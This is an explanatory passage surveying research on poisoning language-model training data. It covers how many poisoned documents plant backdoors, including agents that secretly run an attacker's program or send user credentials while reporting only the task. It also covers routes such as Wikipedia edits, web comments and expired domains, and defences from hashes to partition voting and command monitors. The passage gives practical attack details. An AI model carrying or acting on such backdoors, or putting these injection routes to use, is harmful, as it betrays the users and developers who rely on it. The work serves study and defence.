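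The number is only roughly constant. With 250 documents, the smallest model changed later than the others, and its perplexity had risen by about 240 by the end, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. The models also changed much more abruptly than the example with two weights, where the gap closes smoothly. That example can explain why clean data make little difference, but not why a backdoor appears suddenly.

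### Other behaviours and later stages of training

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They took a copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, saved halfway through its original training run, and continued training it with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates (the share of triggered inputs on which the model switched language), even when the poison rate differed.

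The position of the poison in pretraining made little difference either. The researchers took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through its training, from halfway and from near the end. Training on four batches of purely poisoned text gave the attack a high success rate in all three, although the last copy had been trained on about four times as much clean text as the first.

The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. The training program adjusts the weights once per batch, so ten poisoned examples in one batch affect only one adjustment, while ten in separate batches affect ten. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of successive adjustments the poisoned examples affect. In a realistic attack on a huge corpus, poisoned documents would rarely share a batch, so that number would be almost the same as the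 number of poisoned documents.

In post-training, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language-switching backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

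Other training choices had a larger effect. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each adjustment. When the researchers lowered its multiplier from 16 to 1 in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. In Llama, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start of post-training but not at the end, after the model had trained on clean data. They have no good explanation for this, and the idea that clean data leave the trigger alone does not predict it. A figure such as 250 therefore applies only to a particular behaviour and training procedure.

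### What further clean training removes

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor in Pythia. They first poisoned the model until the backdoor worked almost every time, and then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The speed at which the attack success rate fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to reveal a rule.

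The same clean training made the backdoor more precise. Soon after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to patterns that only resembled the trigger. These accidental activations disappeared quickly, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. An attacker could therefore benefit if the poison appeared early in pretraining, because accidental activations are one of the few signs a user might notice.

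Post-training can remove a backdoor much faster if it contains the right examples. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers gave the poisoned models questions in German with answers in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. These examples taught the exact opposite of the hidden behaviour, and a developer who does not know what the attacker planted may not have any like them.

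Earlier studies disagreed about whether backdoors persist. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors producing gibberish survived post-training, but those meant to bypass safety training mostly did not. Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors survive realistic post-training, so they do not claim to have shown a complete attack, from a poisoned document to a finished product.

### A backdoor that makes an agent act

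Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed an attack through the whole process and tested a far more dangerous behaviour. Their models were agents, language models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same corpus of 100 billion tokens, after poisoning 0.1% of it. In post-training, which used only clean data, the models learned to imitate good answers, then to favour answers that people preferred, and finally to solve command-line tasks that a program could check.

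The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a sequence of characters that does not occur in normal text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was a type of file path that might appear naturally on the computers of a chosen company. It requires no further action from the attacker after the poisoning, because the victim's own request contains the trigger.

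They tested each finished agent on about 1,000 triggered prompts and gave it 32 tries at each. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Trigger and measure | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at least one success in 32 tries | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary, single try | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare, at least one success in 32 tries | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
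| Rare, single try | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The figures for 32 tries are higher because a prompt counts as a success if any of its tries succeeds. They are a reasonable measure of the danger from an agent that many people use, since an attacker needs the program to run only once. The single-try figures better describe what one user would experience. If every prompt with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance of success on each try, about 44% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts.

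Chance also had a large effect. For the middle-sized model with the ordinary trigger, three runs averaged 51.9% but ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The largest model's results varied less, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

The backdoor almost never appeared on clean prompts. The finished agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of 300 command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on versions of the test prompts without the rare trigger. Models trained without poison never produced it. The poison did not reduce general ability either. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five common tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

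A test immediately after pretraining would also have understated the danger. At that stage, the largest model with the ordinary trigger had an average success rate of 30.2% in 32 tries, and one of the three runs reached only 1.3%. The model had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. The first stage of clean post-training taught it that format, and the average rose to 92.0%, then hardly changed during the two later stages.

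How the attacker wrote the documents mattered more than any of the post-training. The results in the table come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. At the same poison rate, when the documents were instead imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, success in 32 tries fell from 92.7% to 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and from 10.5% to 0.0% for the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not remove a false belief that the training data never contradicts. They did not test this directly, though it resembles the explanation for why the count matters.

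### Why 0.1% is not a small number

In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues used 50,000 documents for a rate of 0.01%, so 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 that produced gibberish. The difference in tokens is smaller, a factor of about 240, because the documents Hu and colleagues used averaged about 200 tokens and those in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680.

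They also tried smaller amounts of poison, but could afford only one run for each. These are the results for the model with 4 billion weights:

| Poisoned documents | Approximate tokens | Trigger | At least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 100 million | Rare | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | Rare | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | Rare | 1.4% |
| 250 | 50,000 | Ordinary | 0.0% |

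The 20.0% comes from the most successful of the three runs behind the earlier average of 10.5%. The result was slightly higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. The finished agents never ran the command in any of the five runs with 250 documents, which covered the three model sizes and both triggers.

The run with 2,500 documents can be roughly compared with the gibberish experiment, because it contained slightly more poisoned text than the 420,000 tokens that were enough there. The attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap, since an agent has to produce one exact command in the middle of an unrelated task, whereas almost any nonsense counts as gibberish. Still, this result is strong evidence that 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour.

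The claim that the required number of poisoned documents is nearly constant concerns how that number changes as the training set grows, not how large it is, so the result from Hu and colleagues does not refute it. A complex behaviour might need 500,000 documents and still need no more than that in a corpus a hundred times larger. Testing this would require measuring the smallest number that works at several corpus sizes, which Hu and colleagues did not do. Their closest comparison is inconclusive. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on a corpus suited to its size. This pattern fits neither a fixed count nor a fixed rate, and single runs vary too much to explain it.

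The ordinary trigger was by far the more dangerous. Its threshold in the largest model could lie anywhere between 250 and 500,000 documents, because the researchers tested nothing in between.

Both studies also used models far smaller than the leading ones. The largest model in the gibberish experiment had 13 billion weights, and Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or holds for more harmful behaviour. The experiment with agents gives some reason to expect that larger models are easier to poison. Models of three sizes were trained on the same 500,000 poisoned documents, and the attack succeeded more often as model size increased. Hu and colleagues therefore expect the problem to be at least as severe in commercial models, but three sizes, the largest with 4 billion weights, are a weak basis for that extrapolation. Many developers now also train models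 on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this stage on backdoors is unknown.

If the attack depends on the proportion of poisoned data, reaching a rate of 0.1% in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would require about 50 million documents of the length used for the agents. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, 500,000 would still be enough.

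## How tampered data reaches a training set

In the experiments on poisoned models, the researchers added the poisoned documents to the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to get them in through a source that the developer trusts or does not check closely.

Many earlier studies assumed that an attacker could get tampered data into a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, gave the first practical demonstration for the huge datasets developers collect from the web. They examined Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and image datasets that consist of links to other people's websites.

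### Public web pages

Most pretraining text comes from public web pages, often through Common Crawl, an archive of billions of pages. The owner of a site controls what appears there, but many owners let strangers add text. A stranger's text can reach a model only if the crawler copies the page while the text is on it, the program that extracts plain text keeps it, and the developer's filters accept the page.

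Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopaedia, and a false edit present when a copy is made stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from records of past edits that an attacker with good timing could get false text into 6.5% of the articles in an English copy. The median for 35 other languages was 8.2%. Bans and limits on how fast people can edit would make the real figures lower. The researchers suggested that Wikipedia hold back each copy and apply later corrections before releasing it. On the English edition, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

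Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied readers' comments, which appear on many kinds of site. They estimated the chance that an attempted comment ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

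For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4%. They then took copies of such pages, replaced real comments with short poisoned ones and ran a standard extraction program, which kept 71.9% of them. Finally they applied the filters used for Dolma 3. General rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a test for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality test let through 47.1% of the rest. Together the filters kept about 5.5%, so the result is

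0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Most of these have no comments, so the attacker would post on only about 6,300 of them. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker, because the researchers only simulated the injection. They posted comments only on their own test sites, so their 3.4% counts pages that display comments, including those that would reject a stranger's. A separate count in the same paper found that only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000, even before moderators and spam filters removed anything. An attacker who chose English-language pages would need fewer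 attempts, since the test for English would then remove less.

The target of 250 is also uncertain. It comes from the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 included comments, and over six million attempts, to match the 420,000 tokens in that experiment.

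Graf and colleagues used the same method to rule out advertising as another route. Advertisers place text on pages they do not own, usually through automated networks. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because the crawler saves a page before its advertisements load. When they opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames that text extraction does not read. The little text they found in the slots came from automatic suggestions or stray program code, not from advertisers.

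### What poisoned comments did to models

To test whether such comments would have an effect, Graf and colleagues trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on Dolma 3 web text, mixed with short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model new statements in two versions, with the company names swapped, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's chosen company. Models trained without the poisoned texts did so slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models did so when the poisoned texts were written as conversations.

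| Model size (weights) | After pretraining, 0.001% poison | After pretraining, 0.1% poison | After post-training, 0.001% poison | After post-training, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the higher poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect through clean post-training and the largest kept 14%. Any single difference of a few points after post-training is hard to interpret, because there were only 20 test items for each pair of companies.

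At the lower rate, the effect after pretraining grew with model size. The larger models' training data also contained more poison, because the researchers trained every model on about 40 tokens of text per weight. At a rate of 0.001%, that came to about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. This fits the earlier evidence that the amount of poison can matter more than its share of the data.

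Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend after post-training, but they counted how often an agent ran an attacker's program after a specific trigger, while Graf and colleagues measured a general preference that needed no trigger. Ordinary post-training conversations may include balanced product comparisons, which would weaken such a preference, but they almost never contain a particular company's file path. Neither study tested whether this explains the opposite trends.

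The studies also found different results on how best to write the poison. In the experiment with agents, plain statements worked far better than imitation conversations. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, plain text without conversation labels had a strong effect after pretraining (18.2 points) but none after post-training. Neither study is therefore enough to conclude that larger models are generally safer or more vulnerable.

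### Datasets distributed as lists of links

Many image datasets are too large, or too risky under copyright law, to distribute as files. The publisher instead releases a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever owns a domain at the time of the download controls what the user receives. If the original owner has let the domain expire, a stranger can buy it and replace the images that the publisher saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

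LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million captioned images. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of it, or roughly 40,000 images, for about $60 a year. When COYO-700M appeared in August 2022, expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of its images, because collecting the list had taken nearly a year.

To test whether people still downloaded datasets distributed as lists of image links, Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each of ten such datasets. They logged each request and returned an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

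They also tested attacks that left the captions unchanged. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The model then misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. Another version of the attack made a safety filter label a harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had used this attack. In one dataset they found a single suspicious domain, whose new owner, a speculator, returned an advertisement for every image. The search in LAION-400M was less conclusive because about 175 million of its images had changed within months of release, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand of the domains involved.

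After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets (CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and three larger LAION lists) began publishing a cryptographic hash for every image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different hash. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to the download program responsible for about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

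The check stops split-view poisoning but discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize images or save them in another format, and either change produces a new hash. A user who enforced the check would lose 1.8 million images that were still available. This loss may be one reason the practice did not spread further. Three datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes when the researchers later updated the paper.

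### Repositories, contractors, users and other models

Developers also download complete datasets from shared repositories such as Hugging Face. The account holder controls the files, so tampering requires a malicious account holder or an attacker who steals the account or breaks in through a software flaw. For the tampering to succeed, the developer must also accept the altered version without comparing it to an earlier one. A hash published by the same account gives little protection, because the attacker can replace that too.

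Contractors write and rate many of the answers used in post-training. The developer chooses these people and can usually trace each answer to its author, so a contractor who plants bad data is more likely to be caught than someone who posts an anonymous comment. But the contractor needs far less material. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 90 examples were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one person could write that many. The examples would have to get past reviewers, which is plausible if each answer looks reasonable and no reviewer knows the trigger. An employee who can edit the finished dataset avoids that review.

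Some developers also train on users' conversations or on their ratings of answers. One user has little influence where thousands of others rate similar answers, so an attacker would need to use many accounts or target a subject few people ask about. The developer would also have to train on the ratings without noticing the coordination.

Text generated by another model can be influenced by that model's developer and by anyone who has tampered with the model. A hidden behaviour can pass into the new training set if it appears in the generated text and the checks miss it. A backdoor that needs a rare trigger would seldom appear in the text, because ordinary prompts would not activate it. A false belief is more likely to spread, since it can affect any answer on the subject.

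Developers also use models to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To see what this does to poison, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase poisoned pages:

| Poison in the original page | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger for bypassing safety training | 6.7% |
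| Claim that one product or company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all of the crude poison but left about two thirds of the claims. It also kept 70.0% of the harmful answers that accompanied the safety-bypass trigger, though it usually removed the trigger. A model trained on the rewritten pages would be less likely to learn the backdoor, but its training data would still contain most of the harmful text.

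### The Pravda network

The Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites has received the most attention of any real attempt. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and later investigators counted more than 3.6 million articles from that year alone. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project introduced the term "LLM grooming" for this kind of mass publishing, but in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they described influencing chatbots only as the network's "potential intent".

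Leaked documents give clearer evidence of intent by another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. According to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, the agency planned about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The plans do not show that any platform learned from the pages.

There is good evidence that Pravda articles have reached Common Crawl, an archive used for training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found 37 of the network's English articles there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl contains roughly two billion items, so even if all 40,000 had been in one crawl, they would have made up about 0.002% of it. They could still be a large share of the crawl's material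 on an obscure subject.

Developers' filters may then remove the tampered data. The TildeOpen developers excluded the Pravda sites and other outlets under European Union sanctions, and they knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered propaganda in this way. General quality filters are not designed to remove propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two widely used corpora that had already been filtered. Much of this material is ordinary news rather than poison, but its presence shows that state control of an outlet does not keep its articles out of these corpora.

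Most of the widely reported findings are about chatbots' answers. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that ten AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, found much lower rates. In April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four used the site to support the claim.

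The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters and for not publishing the full set. In their own study, nearly all citations of Pravda sites were in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. They conclude that the cause is a lack of reliable information rather than successful manipulation. But both explanations can be true, because a network that publishes millions of articles can deliberately fill such gaps.

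Neither audit shows that training on Pravda articles changed a model, because a chatbot connected to a search engine can find a new article and repeat its claims without any change to its weights. The chatbot's developer can stop this by blocking the site, but blocking is less effective once the claims have spread elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia, which many developers include in their training data.

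The closest evidence of learning involves a different source, the Russian state broadcaster RT. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, the opening sentence of a 2023 RT article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, so the model had very probably trained on it. However, DFRLab tested the model before post-training, so the result does not show how a finished chatbot would answer a question about the laboratories.

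The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Most Pravda articles are too recent for this test because Llama's training data end in December 2023. DFRLab still predicts that the archived articles will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers. That may happen on subjects that few other sources cover, but testing it would require comparing models trained with and without the articles.

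DFRLab also cites the result that 250 documents can poison a model, but that result concerned a rare trigger. Training data contains many other articles about the war in Ukraine, so changing a model's answers about the war could take far more documents.

### Poison Fountain and Nightshade

Some people poison data openly, as a protest or to protect their work. Poison Fountain, an anonymous campaign that began in early 2026, asks website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers deliberately faulty material, such as computer code with subtle errors. Owners can tell from their sites' logs that a crawler collected the material, but not whether the developer later filtered it out or trained on it. Correct code in the training data also works against faulty code that has no trigger. The effect of such faulty code should therefore depend more on its share of the data than the effect of a backdoor does,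 and a few hundred files would probably achieve little.

Nightshade, the attack on image generators by Shan and colleagues, has much stronger evidence from the laboratory than from commercial models. The researchers later released the method as a free program for artists, who use it to alter pictures before publishing them in the hope of making unlicensed training costly. The experiments concentrated the altered images on one concept, however, while artists' work covers many. A developer may also resize or filter the pictures before training. Downloads of the program indicate artists' interest in it, but measuring its effect on a commercial model would require knowing which altered pictures were in the training data.

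## Detecting, removing and preventing poisoned data

A developer can look for poison in the data before training, limit its influence during training, or examine the finished model for its effects. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the published defences in this order. A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier can usually only examine the finished model, because it never sees the training data.

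### Provenance records and hashes

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, when the developer obtained it and who has changed it since. Once somebody has found poisoned examples by other means, the developer can use the record to remove everything from the same website, contractor or account, and to identify which models trained on that data.

Hashes can reveal only changes made after the developer records them. Suppose a hospital computes a hash for every X-ray file on Monday and keeps the list where an intruder cannot edit it. If someone alters an image on Tuesday, the file will no longer match its hash, but an image altered on Sunday will still match because the hospital computed its hash from the altered file.

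A digital signature also gives evidence of who approved the file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature. An attacker who replaces both a file and its hash still cannot sign the new version without the key.

### Filtering out duplicates and unusual examples

Deduplication deletes repeated text, so an attacker who posts the same comment on thousands of pages may end up with a single copy in the training set. Deduplication would not have stopped the gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues, because each poisoned document contained different random tokens.

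An outlier filter might have stopped that attack, because long runs of random tokens are very unusual in ordinary text. The filter scores each example by how unusual it is, for instance by its word frequencies, and discards those with the highest scores.

Even a good filter discards far more clean text than poisoned text. Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly discards 5% of the clean documents. It removes 225 poisoned documents and about 50,000 clean ones, so a person checking the discarded documents would have to read more than 200 for each poisoned one. The 25 poisoned documents that remain may be too few to plant a backdoor, but an attacker who expects the filter can submit 2,500, and 250 will get through.

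Outlier filters also discard clean data that is rare, such as X-rays from portable machines. This can leave a gap in the training data that makes the model unreliable for a small group of patients.

Filters can miss poisoned data that looks normal. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that word-frequency checks and a language model acting as a judge stopped standard attacks, but one new attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. They recommend adding provenance checks and audits of the finished model. In most of their tests, the attacker had supplied the whole training set, and the attack's success depended on how much of the data was poisoned, so a developer who mixes data from many sources is probably safer than these results suggest.

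### Letting many models vote

Some defences limit the influence of poisoned data that gets into the training set. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every new input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding one example cannot move any other. Adding one poisoned X-ray therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote on each input.

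Suppose 1,000 models vote on an X-ray, with 620 votes for "normal" and 380 for "needs attention". At worst, each poisoned example switches one vote from "normal" to "needs attention", which narrows the gap by two.

| Poisoned examples added | Votes for "normal" | Votes for "needs attention" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 620 | 380 |
| 60 | 560 | 440 |
| 119 | 501 | 499 |
| 120 | 500 | 500 |

"Normal" still wins with 119 poisoned examples, but 120 produce a tie, and the answer then depends on the tie-breaking rule. In general, if the leading label has *a* votes and the next has *b*, an attacker must add or remove more than (*a* − *b* − 1) / 2 examples, rounded down, to change the answer.

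Altering an image counts as removing one example and adding another, because the new version may belong in a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only 59 altered images.

This calculation assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of a model. The guarantee holds without anyone finding the poison, even if the models that cast the 620 votes have already trained on it. If the attacker added no more than 119 examples, training without them would have produced the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

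The largest possible guarantee is about half the number of models, but adding models leaves each with less training data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on 60,000 handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs. The last column shows how many added or removed images the vote could withstand on at least half of the test images.

| Training set | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Images withstood |
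|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Fifty examples were enough for a model to learn digits fairly well, but not photographs. With 1,000 models, the vote was wrong on more than half of the photographs, so a correct answer could not be guaranteed for those. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) generalises this pattern. If the training set has *N* examples and a model needs *n* of them to learn a task, voting can withstand a number of poisoned examples proportional to *N* / *n*. According to the conjecture, no defence can do much better.

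### Why voting does not suit large language models

Developers train large language models on nearly all the suitable text they can collect, so they could not add much more to make up for dividing it among many models. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, all in agreement. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 519 million each. At the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights, while the whole corpus is enough for one with 13 billion. Training every model on the whole corpus would not help, because each poisoned document would then reach all of them.

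The developer would also have to store 501 models and run all of them for every answer. Language models have to vote on one token at a time because whole answers rarely match word for word. Each model must wait for the result of each vote before computing the next token.

Voting is more practical in post-training, where datasets are smaller. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, made 500 copies of a model with one billion weights and trained each copy on 100 of 50,000 examples of an agent using software tools. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent use a different tool. Training all the copies took less than two hours on one chip, but each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would restore the speed but require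 many more chips. The guarantee doesn't cover pretraining. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could have changed every vote.

Voting can protect a model against actual attacks much larger than the guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of a dataset used to teach models which answers people prefer, and divided it among 20 copies of a model. With 20 voters, the guarantee covers at most nine altered examples, but in the case where a single model was most vulnerable, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

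A developer might also need fewer models if it can prove how well each one resists poison. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtained stronger guarantees with this approach from a few models than from a very large number. But the method works only against altered labels and applies to very wide networks, so it does not yet help with language models.

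### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

Trigger search starts with a suspected behaviour and looks for an input that causes it. For an image classifier, a program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give the same label to a set of ordinary images. The program adjusts the patch much as training adjusts the model's weights, but keeps the weights fixed. If a patch of a few pixels makes the model label every image "normal", the model may well have a backdoor.

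Text is harder to search for triggers because a word cannot change by a small amount, and because the searcher usually has to guess the hidden behaviour. With a classifier, the searcher has only a few labels to try, but a language model could produce almost anything after a trigger.

Other methods inspect activations, the numbers that a model's units compute for each input. Triggered inputs may produce activations that cluster separately from those of ordinary inputs. Looking for such a cluster works best when the defender already has some triggered inputs, for example in a suspect training set.

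Developers can also train the model further on clean data, but the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted faded slowly unless the new examples contradicted the hidden behaviour.

### Catching a hidden command without its trigger

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor into AI agents and tested several ways to detect it. They trained agents with 4 and 8 billion weights on conversations about command-line tasks. When the date in an agent's instructions fell in 2026, the agent did its task but also sent the user's credentials to the attacker, and its reply mentioned only the task. At the standard setting, the backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and activated on at most 0.6% of others. Ordinary benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned agents from clean ones.

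To find out how many poisoned examples the attack requires, the researchers trained the smaller model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when the dataset was so small that 750 would have been almost half of it. Backdoors were commonly installed in runs with about 1,000 or more poisoned examples.

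These numbers are not a safe limit. In four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned examples and the same clean data, the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, depending on the random seed. An agent that leaks credentials on 23% of triggered requests is still dangerous. The figure of 750 applies to only one behaviour in one model, and Souly and colleagues needed far fewer examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages.

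The share of clean data affected how well backdoors stayed hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did so. An attacker who uses too much poisoned data therefore risks discovery in ordinary use.

The researchers' method for finding the backdoor without its trigger relies on temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model chooses unlikely tokens. At temperature *T*, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a harmless command has a probability of 99.99% and a malicious one 0.01%, a temperature of 2 raises the malicious command's probability to about 1%. A hidden command that almost never appears in normal use may therefore show up in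 a few thousand tries.

At this temperature, the six poisoned models produced the malicious command in response to 2.1% to 4.1% of requests that lacked the trigger. Clean models trained on the same conversations never produced it in 12,000 tries at high temperatures. The researchers flagged any model that produced the command in more than 0.5% of 3,000 tries, which identified all six poisoned models and neither of the two clean ones.

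A real defender should expect more errors, because Pallakonda and colleagues knew exactly which command to look for, and a clean model had almost no chance of producing it by accident. A defender who didn't know the command would need a program that recognises malicious commands in general. The researchers built a small classifier to do this, but in a separate test it wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands, an error rate that could easily hide a signal of 2% to 4%. They have not tested the method with such a classifier.

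They used the same classifier in a monitor that checks commands before an agent runs them. When the classifier labels a command as critical, a language model reads the conversation that led to the command and decides whether the user's request justifies it. The monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. However, all the malicious commands were the same, so this result does not show how well the monitor would catch other attacks. An advantage of the monitor is that it needs neither the weights nor the training data.

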